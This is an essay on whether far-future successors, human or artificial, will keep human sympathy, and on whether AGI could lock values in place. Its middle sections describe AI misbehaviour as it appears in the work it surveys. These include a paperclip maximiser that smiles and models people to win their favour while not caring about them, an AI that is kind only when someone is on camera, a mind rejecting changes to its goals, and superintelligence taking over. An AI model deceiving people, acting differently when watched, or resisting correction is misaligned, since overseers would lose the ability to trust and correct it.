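# Choosing the Values of Far-Future Successors, and Whether a Value Can Survive a Change of Form

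## What the question asks

People alive today may influence what their successors in the far future care about. Those successors might be ordinary human descendants, people with technologically altered brains, or artificial minds. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about how far this influence reaches and whether anyone has the right to use it. Much of the argument concerns one value, caring when others suffer, which many people would hope to find in their successors whatever else had changed.

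A mother sees her small son burn his hand on a stove. She winces and, before thinking, holds his hand under cold water. Very far in the future, a successor has no body and nothing that corresponds to a wince. It registers that another mind is suffering and acts to end the suffering, with no further purpose. Has the successor kept the value the mother had, and could anyone alive today have decided that it would?

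These are separate questions. Whether anyone could have decided it depends on power over later values, while whether the successor has kept what the mother had is a question of identity, of when a changed value is still the same value. Someone with complete control over all later minds would still have to know whether to preserve the wince, the helping, or something behind both. And proving that the successor shares the mother's value would not give anyone the means to create that successor. The answers do affect each other, though. If the mother's value requires a wince, preserving it means preserving something close to a human nervous system, and few futures will qualify. There are many more ways to succeed if a settled disposition to relieve suffering for its own sake is enough.

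### Empathy and sympathy

Empathy is understanding another mind by making one's own mind run the same way. Sympathy is being moved by what another feels, so that their pain or joy becomes a reason to act. A good swindler has plenty of empathy but may have no sympathy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, draws roughly this distinction in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He argues that people can't work out a human brain from the outside, as they might a car, so they use their own brains as a model to predict other people. He thinks evolution got from empathy to sympathy by a short step, perhaps beginning with mothers.

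The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word "empathy" into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*. Before then, writers had only "sympathy". David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), used it for the way people receive one another's feelings and opinions "by communication", which is closer to catching a mood than to kindness. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), extended it to fellow-feeling with any passion, including joy and gratitude, and thought it came from imagining oneself in the other person's place.

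Smith also wrote about a mother whose ill infant is moaning. He thought the infant feels only the uneasiness of the moment, while the mother also knows how helpless it is and is terrified of what may follow.

Since the 1980s psychologists have distinguished more finely between emotional contagion, empathy, sympathy and personal distress. A newborn that cries because another newborn is crying shows emotional contagion. Empathy requires knowing that the shared feeling is about the other person. Sympathy, which many psychologists call empathic concern, is sorrow or concern *for* the other person, and personal distress is being upset on one's own account by what the other person is going through. Sympathy in this sense doesn't require feeling what the other person feels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a detached recognition that someone is in need might be enough. Empathy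 also doesn't reliably produce sympathy. People in the helping professions sometimes burn out, and a person can feel another's pain so strongly that they have no attention left for the other person.

Whether the successor has sympathy depends on the definition. If sympathy means hurting when another hurts, the successor lacks it, and the only remaining question is whether the loss matters. In the psychologists' sense, the successor might have sympathy, but this is doubtful because they still regard sympathy as an emotion, and it is unclear whether the successor has emotions. A mismatch between its state and the sufferer's would not rule sympathy out, because the mother in Smith's example sympathizes with her infant without feeling what the infant feels.

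A loose definition, in turn, may include too much. A commenter called byrnema, replying to MinibearRex's 2013 LessWrong repost of *Sympathetic Minds*, took sympathy to be knowing that others feel bad and caring about it, without feeling bad oneself. The commenter then wondered whether people are sympathetic to a crop when they protect it from pests. Presumably they are not, because they protect it for the harvest. The successor in the example is supposed to differ from the farmer because it holds the end of suffering as a terminal value, something it cares about for its own sake.

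### Three senses of choosing

Present people could "choose" later values in three senses, which differ greatly in strength. They might merely influence those values, so that the values would have been different if present people had acted differently. They might steer them, changing them in a direction that somebody predicted and wanted. Or they might fix them, so that later holders never move away from them.

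The first farmers influenced the future without steering it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes how farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies grew larger and, over thousands of years of fighting for territory, drove foragers out or turned them into farmers. Early farmers ate worse and had more disease than foragers. Most people would probably have refused the change, but Stone Age people had no way to decide anything together on that scale. John Adams, by contrast, was trying to steer. In a 1787 remark that Assadi quotes, he predicted that American institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years", which allows for a lot of change along the way, and he concluded that they had better begin right.

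So far, no one has been able to fix the values of their distant successors. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill attributes this to three limits: people die, they have only rough control over what the next generation will value, and they can't trust any institution they leave behind to keep pursuing what they wanted. He thinks new technology could remove all three, which is one of the most contested claims in the debate.

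An objection to one sense of choosing may not apply to the others. Robin Hanson, an economist, argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) that humans are culturally very plastic. He says that cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, at rates roughly tracking technology and the economy, and that those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. On this argument, our descendants will soon have quite different values even if nobody builds an artificial mind. This counts against fixing values by the ordinary means of schooling and law. It doesn't count against influence, and it counts only partly against steering, since the results of fast change can still depend on where it starts. MacAskill gives the example of which country comes to dominate the world after superintelligent AI arrives. That country's form of government might later change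 dramatically, but the long-run future might still be predictably better or worse because that country, rather than another, became dominant.

Ignorance raises a different difficulty. Assadi remarks that choosing the future would take a great deal of knowledge about long-run consequences, and he thinks it very doubtful that anyone will have it. Without that knowledge, people would struggle to steer the future, but they would still influence it. With enough power, they might even fix a value whose effects they had badly misjudged, which is probably the worst combination. The moral objection that present people should not decide for their successors is strongest against fixing values, and it has hardly any force against mere influence, because no generation can avoid having some.

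### A value, its form and its bearer

Ibo van de Poel (2022) reports in *Understanding value change* that many psychologists follow Shalom Schwartz, who defined values as beliefs about desirable ends or behaviour that "transcend specific situations". At any given time, such a value has to work through particular feelings, concepts, rules and practices, which are its form. Its bearer is the kind of being that holds it. In the mother's case, the value might be that other people's suffering matters for its own sake. The form includes the wince, the idea of a burn and the habit of reaching for cold water, and the bearer is a human being. The successor has a different form and is a different kind of bearer, and the dispute is over whether it also has a different value.

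Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, give an example on a smaller scale. People used to understand privacy mostly in terms of space, such as having a room of one's own, and now commonly understand it in terms of information. The older understanding has not gone away. When Google tried out its Glass eyewear, people found it intrusive even when it was collecting nothing. This could be one value in two forms or two values that share a name, and we can't tell which without a criterion for when two values are the same.

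Their example of battery cages is clearer. When the European Union outlawed the cages, farmers had to house their animals differently, but animal welfare need not have changed in meaning or importance. In car safety, the concerns stayed the same but their ranking changed. Designers first concentrated on drivers and passengers and only gradually gave more weight to cyclists and pedestrians. Similarly, a successor might keep sympathy in a form that the mother would recognise at once, including the wince, but rank it below so many other things that the successor never acted on it.

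People also disagree about how much it matters who or what holds a value. Hanson asks whether it can make such a difference that some descendants come from "metal and math" and others from sex and parenting. Most people who answered him said they would share far more values with even badly changed humans than with machines. He complained that they could not explain much about why.

Societies also hold values, and these can differ from the values of their members. Van de Poel cites the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's example of female genital cutting in countries such as Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, where the practice is widespread although surveys show low support for it. People go along because each believes that the others approve. A future society might similarly relieve suffering because everybody follows rules that require it, without anyone caring about those rules. Anyone who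 hopes that successors will keep sympathy has to say whether such a society would have kept it.

### How values change

Value drift is change in values that nobody chose and that earlier holders might not endorse. How much values have drifted depends partly on what one counts as a change. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz recounts an exchange in which Hanson's opponent doubted that human values had changed much. Hanson answered that they had, on gender, family, work, religion and any other topic people might care about. Schwartz's theory is that there are ten basic values, the same everywhere, and that only their relative importance can shift. Hanson and Schwartz could therefore look at the same history and disagree about whether any value in it was new.

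Selection is a change in how common different values are, caused by their holders spreading, surviving or winning power at different rates. For example, if minds without sympathy outcompete minds with it, sympathy becomes rare even if every sympathetic mind stays sympathetic.

Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman apply the idea to values in *AGI and Lock-in*. Before the event, powerful actors might come to hold many different values, and afterwards only a much smaller set has any real chance. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost all the work humans do.) A locked-in society can still change within this narrower range, for instance through booms and busts. Lock-in can also happen without anyone intending it. Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), accuses MacAskill of mixing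 up two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids deviation. In the other, competition in a stable world continues until the fittest values are the most common, without anyone having chosen them.

Moral realists think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, and anti-realists deny this. A realist can therefore regard a change in values as a discovery or a mistake. If it is true that suffering matters, successors who inquire well may find that out for themselves, and if they abandon the idea for good reasons, perhaps the earlier generation was wrong. An anti-realist has no independent standard and must judge the change by somebody's values, present or future. One possible standard is reflective endorsement, the approval of people who have thought the change through with good information. Even if realism is true, successors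 might know that suffering is bad and not care.

### Five positions

Yudkowsky regards human sympathy as a peculiar product of human evolution, which artificial minds will lack unless people deliberately give it to them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could let those in power design institutions that hold to chosen values indefinitely. Hanson expects that nobody will choose later values, because cultural change and competition will carry descendants of every kind away from what their ancestors wanted. He also voices the objection that such choosing is presumptuous, and calls on people to free their artificial descendants to "choose what they will become" in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). MacAskill wants people today to choose how values change but leave the outcome open, ideally through a long period of safety and debate before anyone does anything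 irreversible.

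## The case that sympathy will be lost unless it is deliberately preserved

Yudkowsky made the case in two essays of 2009. *Sympathetic Minds* explains where human sympathy came from and why a different kind of mind would probably lack it. *Value is Fragile*, also on Read the Sequences, is about what such a mind would make of the future. Neither essay has numbered premises, but together they amount to roughly this:

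1. Human sympathy grew out of the way human brains predict one another, and natural selection favoured it because it led our ancestors to help relatives and allies.
2. A mind with a different design can predict people without mirroring them, so it can understand them perfectly well and have no reason to care about them.
3. A value won't appear in powerful minds, or return once lost, unless something that already holds it brings this about.
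4. Human value has several parts, and the loss of a single one can leave a future worthless.

The conclusion is that the far future will contain neither sympathy nor much else worth having unless people arrange for its most powerful inhabitants to inherit human values in some detail. Without the fourth premise, someone could accept the loss of sympathy and hope that knowledge, beauty or pleasure would make up for it.

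### Why humans wince

Even if people understand each other by running their own brains in the same way, that does not explain why they care what others feel. Yudkowsky thinks shared feeling was a simple way for natural selection to produce help. A parent who shares a child's distress will feed it, pull it back from a fire and look for the thorn in its foot, without needing a separate urge for each. Relatives usually wanted things related to surviving and having children, so families who shared feelings tended to leave more descendants.

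Yudkowsky argues on Read the Sequences that concern for relatives evolved through shared feeling because the brain already mirrored other people's feelings and needed only a small change. A designer might have preferred an abstract desire that relatives should get what they want, but the brain would then have needed a whole definition of "wanting". Sympathy next extended to allies. It was more flexible than the narrow urge to bring friends food that humans could have evolved instead, similar to vampire bats giving one another blood. Someone who smiles when friends smile will do them favours of every kind, and someone who winces when they wince will avoid angering them in situations that no fixed rule would cover. He thinks this mattered because the most formidable human was usually the one who could call on the most friends.

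People can also switch sympathy off, especially towards enemies. Yudkowsky suspects it is on by default, and that a culture has to teach its members to eat strangers but not to help them, though he admits his knowledge of anthropology is limited.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The 2009 essay had relied heavily on mirror neurons, nerve cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another do the same. *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the book's online supplement, explains sympathy without them. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that our ancestors evolved a special mode of pretending to be somebody else, which helped them tell friends from traitors, and that people in this mode partly feel what they imagine.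 Someone who imagines having dropped a rock on a toe, for example, feels a little of the pain.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think it mattered that our ancestors became sociable before they were clever enough to reason out whom to help. As a result, friendship, romantic love and family love blurred into a general goodwill. Aliens who were good at mathematics before they became sociable might have evolved exact instincts instead, with one level of concern for individuals who shared half their heredity and a much lower one for those who shared an eighth. Accidents of culture then played a part too. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that Christian universalism, the idea that God made all human beings, helped to end most slavery. They would like to think that people would have ended it without that idea, but they doubt that history supports this.

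Much of this is conjecture and is presented as such. The argument requires only that sympathy depended on circumstances that other minds won't share, which could still be true if, say, parental care had mattered more and alliances less. The first premise would be doubtful only if the circumstances that produce sympathy turned out to be common.

### Understanding without caring

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Yudkowsky uses it to show what a mind without sympathy would be like. Suppose it is still too weak to do as it likes and has to deal with humans to get its paperclips. It models the people around it to predict how they will react, and does whatever will make them well disposed towards it. It may find it useful to smile when it makes a paperclip. None of this requires it to feel what a human feels. It doesn't even enjoy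 the paperclips, and just picks whichever action leads to the most of them.

Humans predict other humans by imitation because they have no better method. A brain can't use its visual areas for hearing in the dark and then switch them back, but a computer can reassign its hardware from one task to another. An AI that needs to predict someone can therefore run a model of that person on whatever principles suit the job, and keep that model separate from its own goals. Such an AI never has to imagine itself in anyone's place, so it lacks sympathy and even the empathy that a swindler uses to deceive people.

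Yudkowsky warns against picturing the maximiser as an enemy, since hatred is a human attitude too. He suggests that readers imagine being a woodsaw with levers, some of which produce coins if pulled in the right order. His real-life example of the same indifference is natural selection. A fatally wounded animal keeps feeling pain that can no longer help it reproduce, because an anaesthetic wouldn't help it reproduce either.

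The supplement applies this to modern AI, which developers train by gradient descent, a method that improves a network through many small adjustments. Training doesn't start from anything like a human brain. An AI can't discover that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining its own toe, so it has to learn about people from scratch, as things unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare kindness to the blood in an arm. Someone who had only seen biological arms might expect a robot arm to need blood, but a robot arm works without it because it runs on electricity.

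All this makes it plausible that a mind *could* understand people without caring about them. The AI systems that people actually build may not be like that, since they learn from vast amounts of human writing and are not simple maximisers of anything. Even the basic mechanism is in dispute. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that a system that learns what to value will extend its feelings about itself to similar others. *Against empathy-by-default* replies that competent minds keep the two separate, much as liking tofu doesn't make an adult like feta.

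### Why lost values stay lost

A superintelligent mind that valued only paperclips would not come to see making them forever as pointless, though people often assume it would, because the number of paperclips would be its only standard for judging. Joe Carlsmith (2024), a philosopher who finds a good deal of Yudkowsky's picture plausible, gave the example of a chess engine in a lecture at Stanford. However good it gets at chess, it will never decide that it ought to help the meek. Beliefs are different because experience can correct them. An AI with false beliefs about bridges will build bridges that fall down, which gives it a reason to think again. An AI with true beliefs and bad goals will succeed at the wrong thing, and its success will give it no reason to change those goals.

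Yudkowsky therefore says that there is "no free lunch": valuable things appear because something that values them acts to create them. His own history of sympathy shows that this is false if taken literally. Nothing on the prehistoric savannah wanted sympathy to exist, and natural selection produced it by accident, through what he calls evolution's "morally miraculous stupidity". The third premise has to be about a later stage, when powerful minds decide what will exist and leave little room for such accidents. *Losing the Future*, which he wrote with Soares and which is also on If Anyone Builds It, makes the more careful claim that the *main* reason to expect a particular feature of minds in the distant future is that something actively wants it there. That seems right if somebody is in control, but otherwise competition between values may determine which features exist.

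They are also less certain than Yudkowsky was in 2009. If forced to give a number, they would put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at "significantly less than 50 percent", and the chance that it would care about happy consciousness lower still, but neither outcome would shock them. Pleasure, unlike humour, looks to them like a crude solution to a problem that many minds face. Still, their best guess is that efficient thinking doesn't need consciousness. Deep Blue, the chess computer, would not have played better if it had felt pleasure and pain.

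An AI that began with some kindness might also lose it. Yudkowsky and Soares list this among their reasons for doubt in *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, another page of the supplement. Elsewhere, Soares imagines an AI that is nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. When it notices the inconsistency, it could extend its niceness to people it can't see, or decide that the niceness was a quirk and drop it. But a mind that already cares about others for their own sake has a reason to reject any change that would stop it caring. Whether kindness survives therefore depends a lot on how firmly it is established before the mind starts to revise itself.

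### What one missing value can do

Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. He imagines a mind that has nearly every human value but doesn't dislike doing the same thing over and over. It works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.

An intelligent mind need not get bored. Exploring is useful, so an efficient mind new to a town would try several restaurants, but it would then settle on the best and eat there forever. Wanting novelty for its own sake, even when there is nothing more to gain from it, is a human peculiarity.

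Other losses could be as bad. A mind that cared about the feeling of helping a friend, but not whether there was a friend, would spend its time in a pleasant delusion. One that cared about discoveries but not experience might fill the universe with achievements that nobody was there to enjoy, although Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible. He claims that more than one loss would be fatal, not that every loss would be.

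Sympathy isn't among these examples. There is a case for adding it, because Yudkowsky lists it ahead of boredom among the things aliens would need for humans to find them at all congenial, and because he and Soares hope for galaxies full of "entities who care about one another, having fun". Still, the fourth premise is weaker for sympathy than for consciousness, because a future of happy, curious, conscious beings who cared nothing for each other would be bleak but not obviously worthless.

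The examples also share a weakness, which Carlsmith discusses in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). They all remove something completely. Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, has pointed out that by this reasoning human faces are fragile too, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But programs that learn to generate pictures of faces don't leave out the nose. Likewise, an AI that learned its values from people might get them all slightly wrong but leave none out.

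Whether slightly wrong values are good enough depends on how hard the mind optimizes for them. Carlsmith reconstructs the worry from an idea called extremal Goodhart. Let V be the true value of an outcome, and U a slightly mistaken measure of it. Among the options people ordinarily face, outcomes that score high on U also score high on V. A very powerful mind searches a vastly larger set, where the two scores may be unrelated. If they are, we learn nothing about an outcome's V from knowing that it has the highest possible U. We should then expect the outcome to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which has no value.

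Suppose a successor's version of sympathy is a wish for fewer signs of distress. In a nursery, it would comfort crying children. With power over everything, it might fulfill that wish better by preventing anything that can cry from existing. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because someone would still have to show when and why the correlation breaks down.

### A strange future would be welcome

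Yudkowsky doesn't want the future to resemble the present. He would be happy with a galaxy of beings who look nothing like him, trade in goods he can't imagine and enjoy things he couldn't empathize with. He expects this if things go well. He and Soares don't much mind how many eyes our descendants have.

Yudkowsky argues that our successors' values must be inherited from human "morals and metamorals". Morals are what people value, and metamorals are the standards by which they revise what they value, such as the thought that it was arbitrary to care only about one's own tribe. Values can change enormously under such standards. But a change is an improvement only by some criterion, and Yudkowsky says that this criterion exists physically in human brains and nowhere else. Without it, values would still change, but nothing would make them change for the better. Similarly, someone designing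 a better mousetrap may have to give up an old design rule, but giving up every rule would not produce a mousetrap.

Moral realists will object that other minds could discover the criterion for themselves, though those minds would still have to care about it. The claim about human brains also needs qualifying, because AI systems have now learned a great deal about human morality from human writing. But an AI can know our standards in detail without ever using them to judge its own goals.

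Soares likes vanilla ice cream, and he also wants everyone, aliens included, to have whatever they enjoy. He isn't asking for AI that likes vanilla, but he worries that people expect AI to acquire the more generous wish automatically because that wish is so broad. He thinks it is just as much a human value as the taste for vanilla. In his parable, space-faring humans meet the drones of an ant queen. The queen would gladly kill the humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but she finds them too powerful. The humans ask whether a sentient being doesn't naturally respect other sentient beings. The drones answer that this is just something humans do, so people can wish the queen well without giving her any reason to do the same for them.

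He also warns against mistaking complexity for value. An AI with complicated goals might fill galaxies with activity that never repeats but that no one experiences.

The machines themselves may not need sympathy. Replying to readers in 2009, Yudkowsky said that human sympathy was only one way for an AI to be friendly to humans, and not the most reliable, since it would have to be exactly the right kind of sympathy in a mind that works quite differently from ours. If the AI is an unfeeling tool rather than a future citizen, its makers can give it suitable goals directly. Sympathy would then survive in the people it serves and in whatever they become, but a mistake in the tool's goals could still ruin everything.

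### Are other people paperclip maximisers?

If small differences in values lead to worthless futures, many humans' values may lead to them too. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with the best experience repeated forever, or with blissful lives inside a machine that feeds people illusions. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of ruin. If the friends still held these views after careful reflection, and one of them gained control of everything, the result by Yudkowsky's standards would be about as bad as a future full of paperclips.

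People agree about everyday cases partly because they all learned morality from them. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to the train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which train you take, but after that one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map. Similarly, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want above all to reduce suffering, would give much the same advice about a child with a burnt hand. But with unlimited power, sympathy might lead a classical utilitarian to fill the universe with bliss and a negative utilitarian to empty it.

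The same reasoning applies to oneself as well as to other people. A love affair or even a documentary may shift anyone's values a little, so by the strictest standard nobody should trust even their own later self. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks that plenty of humans, even with absolute power, would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But he wants the argument's defenders to explain why it doesn't lead to distrusting everyone.

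Perhaps humans would agree if they thought for long enough. Yudkowsky has written that a paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser don't disagree about anything but merely do different things, and that it would be extreme to say this of two humans, who share a moral frame of reference. Coherent Extrapolated Volition, his proposal for AI that acts on what people would want after such reflection, relies on substantial agreement. Carlsmith calls such convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Yudkowsky and Soares now concede much of the point. On If Anyone Builds It, they recall that legislators with very different politics turned against leaded petrol once it was clear that it damaged children's brains, but they guess that knowledge can settle only some disagreements. They rely instead on the claim that a large majority would rather everyone didn't die. That is surely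 true, and it is enough for their warning about AI, but it doesn't settle whose values the far future should inherit.

A better reply relies on sympathy itself. Extremal Goodhart applies when nothing ties two sets of values together at the extremes. If Alice wants, among other things, for Bob to have what he wants, his values will keep influencing her actions however powerful she becomes, even if they agree about little else. This would explain why a stranger with ordinary sympathy is a less alarming ruler than a paperclip maximiser. It also suggests that sympathy is more important to pass on than most other values, because successors who had it would look after values they didn't share.

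The reply works only if Alice's concern extends to Bob, and human sympathy often stops at the family or the nation. She also has to interpret his wishes sensibly. Soares asks how a mind intent on satisfying a baby's preferences would handle the baby growing up.

Carlsmith himself would shift some of the worry from values to power. Humans have never all wanted the same things, but checks and balances have let them live together without finding out what each would do as dictator of the universe. In his Stanford lecture, Carlsmith added property rights and tolerance, such as the understanding that you don't rearrange a neighbour's garden because you have thought of a better use for it. He doesn't think having many AIs instead of one would be enough, since a world of staple maximisers and thumbtack maximisers might have no place for people. Some of the powerful would have to be good, but they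 wouldn't need sole control, and their values wouldn't need to be exactly right. If so, the fourth premise is much weaker in any future where power stays divided, though it keeps its force if a single mind can take over, as Yudkowsky expects.

### Aliens without human ancestors

In *Three Worlds Collide*, a novella Yudkowsky also published in 2009, a human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who can think and suffer. The Superhappies have eliminated their own pain and want to eliminate everyone else's. Neither species inherited anything from human morality, yet the humans plainly think that what happens to the aliens matters. Some readers have complained that this contradicts *Value is Fragile*, which argues that a future without that inheritance contains almost nothing of worth.

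Defenders answer that fiction isn't evidence. That is true but does little to answer the complaint, which is about what human readers value, not whether such aliens exist. The same complaint can be made using octopuses. If humans died out and octopuses went on to develop art, music and science, some people insist that this would be worth nothing without humans to value it. Others would make sacrifices to bring it about if the alternative was a planet with no civilisation. Human ancestry raises the same difficulty, since it is hard to name the point between *Homo erectus* and ourselves at which a future became worth having.

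Part of the contradiction disappears if we separate caring about aliens from sharing their values. The humans in the story want to save the Babyeaters' children because they don't share the Babyeaters' values. To a sympathetic observer, a galaxy run by Babyeaters would matter a great deal and would be worse than a galaxy of paperclips. The Superhappies are a harder case, because they are happy and care about others, and neither trait came from us. A Superhappy future would lack much that humans prize, but saying it would contain "almost nothing of worth" seems too strong.

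The best response is to narrow the claim. *Sympathetic Minds* already allows that a significant fraction of intelligent alien species might have sympathy, since mirror neurons evolved once and could evolve again. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that they would be saddened, but not shocked, if only 1 percent of aliens cared about beings outside their own species. The two estimates needn't conflict, because concern for one's friends is probably easier to evolve than concern for everybody. Human inheritance is then one of several possible sources of value, and the only one anybody has observed. Yudkowsky and Soares can still argue that an AI is further from us than an octopus is, because no AI's ancestors had bodies to protect or young to raise.

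### Would cooperation bring sympathy back?

If sympathy evolved because it helped our ancestors cooperate, other minds that need to cooperate might develop it too. On this view, successors could lose sympathy and later recover it without anyone's help, because societies without it would work badly.

Yudkowsky answers that cooperation doesn't need sympathy. He imagines unsympathetic aliens who make treaties and keep them for fear of reprisal. They might even cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. They would never be anyone's friends, and they wouldn't feel that they were missing anything. Ants cooperate on a large scale because they are close relatives. Soares adds that artificial minds could rely on a reputation for honesty, let potential partners inspect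 their thinking, or merge with their allies. Our ancestors had none of these last options. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest on If Anyone Builds It that it mattered that early humans had limited ability to deceive each other and to keep track of who was related to whom.

Even minds that came to care about their partners might care in an unfamiliar way. They would need rules for how long to be patient with a partner who lets them down, what counts as cheating, and how far to adopt another's goals. If those rules were very different from ours, their care might not look like kindness to us.

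Critics of Soares argue that this detail weakens his case. He and Yudkowsky mention about ten separate influences on human kindness, among them the exchange of favours, kinship, limited intelligence and religion, but never show that humans were unusually lucky in them. A single rare accident would have been a better reason to expect little kindness elsewhere. Another species would have its own influences, some pushing towards kindness and some away from it, and when many separate influences add up, extreme results become less likely. Humans are also the only example we have, and they turned out at least a little kind. In Soares's paraphrase of the critics' reasoning, one might start from about even odds that the next kind of mind would care slightly about weaker beings, and arguments about contingency could then lower the odds to 10 percent, but not to 0.1 percent.

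The critics use "slightly" to describe a civilisation that spends perhaps a trillionth of its resources on what weaker creatures want. People who protect a rare frog while draining most of the wetlands show about that much concern. It could be enough to keep humanity alive, but it is far from what the mother felt for her son.

One reply, which impressed even a leading critic, is that natural selection made humans kind before they were intelligent enough to work out when kindness didn't benefit them, and has had little time to act on them since. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent, so training has ample opportunity to replace real concern with a calculation of when concern is useful. This would happen only if kindness put the AI at a disadvantage during training, and developers who reward considerate behaviour may be making kindness an advantage.

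Cooperation is therefore a fair reason to expect sympathy among some aliens, particularly social animals of roughly equal strength who can't read each other's minds. It is a much weaker reason to expect sympathy among artificial successors, who may be able to copy themselves and read one another's code, and who would need little help from anyone as weak as a human.

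## The case that later values can be fixed by design

If artificial minds are unlikely to develop sympathy by themselves, anyone who wants it in the far future has to build it in and then preserve it. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would let people record almost any values in fine detail and build institutions that pursue them for millions of years, plausibly trillions. Their argument is about values in general, not sympathy in particular. The same methods would serve a religion, a weapons ban or a dictator's wishes, so they see the possibility as a danger as well as an opportunity.

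### Why nobody has managed it yet

Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also undermine a regime without invading. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, writing for Forethought, cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks Soviet communists lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. New inventions change values too. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them readier to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Even a regime with no foreign enemies needs soldiers and police, who may change sides.

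Rulers also die. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, gives the example of North Korea, where the regime has tried to keep its ideology intact through each succession, but every new leader has differed in personality, health and abilities. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. It is not clear how general this is. Anders Sandberg estimated, in an analysis that Finnveden and his co-authors mention, that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, evidently because most dictators lose power in other ways.

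A ruler who survived would still face MacAskill's other two limits, rough control over the next generation and unreliable institutions. AGI matters to the argument because it might remove all three limits together.

### Storing a mind instead of a text

Until now, people who wanted to bind the future have had to rely mostly on words. Writing helps a good deal, and the Bible influences us more than the views of anyone who lived before writing. But nobody can ask its writers about the dilemmas that new technologies raise, and they didn't record enough of their views for us to work out the answers.

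Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose to store whole minds that could give a view on situations an institution's founders never imagined. Such a mind could be a whole-brain emulation, which is a working copy of a particular person's brain in software, or a newly designed AI that has spent a long time discussing awkward cases with the founders and holds a huge amount of data about them. The three expect new designs to work better than emulations because human values drift with hunger, age and social pressure. People also have aims that refer to themselves, so two copies of one person might come into conflict because each wanted its own happiness.

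Shulman described a forerunner of the scheme in 2010. In his "superorganisms", many copies of one emulation work for a shared aim and are ready to sacrifice themselves for it. The copies start with the motives and loyalties of the saved emulation, and its owners can test the copies exhaustively in staged situations. Experience would later change the copies, so they agree to be deleted after a limited time.

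In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson took Shulman to be assuming that a mind's values fit into a fairly small file, which takes almost no resources to store however large the mind is. If that were true, fixing values would mainly mean protecting the file. Jim Buhler, a reader, made this point about an online summary of *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), and Finnveden agreed that most of the paper's precautions against drift would then be unnecessary. The three had mostly assumed the opposite, because humans seem to hold their values in a scattered mixture of intuitions, rules of thumb and habits of thought. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also rejects the idea that a mind has a separate "value" module. If values are scattered, preserving them means preserving most of the mind.

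### The arithmetic of repair

Stored data decays, but a computer can repair it by comparing copies. Take a single bit, a 0 or a 1. Suppose a computer keeps three copies, and each has a probability p = 0.01 of flipping to the wrong value in a given period. At the end of the period the computer resets all three to whatever the majority show. This goes wrong only if at least two copies flip in the same period, which has the probability

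3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

or about 0.0003. A single copy would fail more than thirty times as often. With nine copies, at least five would have to flip together, and the probability falls to about 1.2 in 100 million.

The repairs have to be regular. After 100 periods without repairs, each copy would have about a 43% chance of being wrong, and a vote among nine copies would give the wrong answer about a third of the time.

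Real hardware is far more reliable than this example. A commenter called trammell asked Finnveden and colleagues how much storage it would take to keep a petabyte, about eight million billion bits, free of errors for a billion years. Finnveden used a published failure rate for computer memory of about 1.5 flips per 100 billion bits per day. At that rate, a single unprotected bit has a 0.4 percent chance of lasting a billion years. With three copies and daily repair, the petabyte would still contain about a million errors. With five copies, it would have a 99.99 percent chance of surviving intact. Finnveden then allowed for earthquakes and careless deletions by assuming five such stores in different places, with any lost store replaced within a day, which brings the total to 25 times the original storage.

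Trammell wondered whether a civilisation that gave up 96 percent of its storage to backups would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden thought it would if it backed up all its data this way, but that it could protect just a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers. Better codes than plain copying also exist. So the storage part of the argument looks sound, as long as the civilisation keeps replacing worn-out hardware. Formation Research also accept this part, but add that nobody has worked on it explicitly since.

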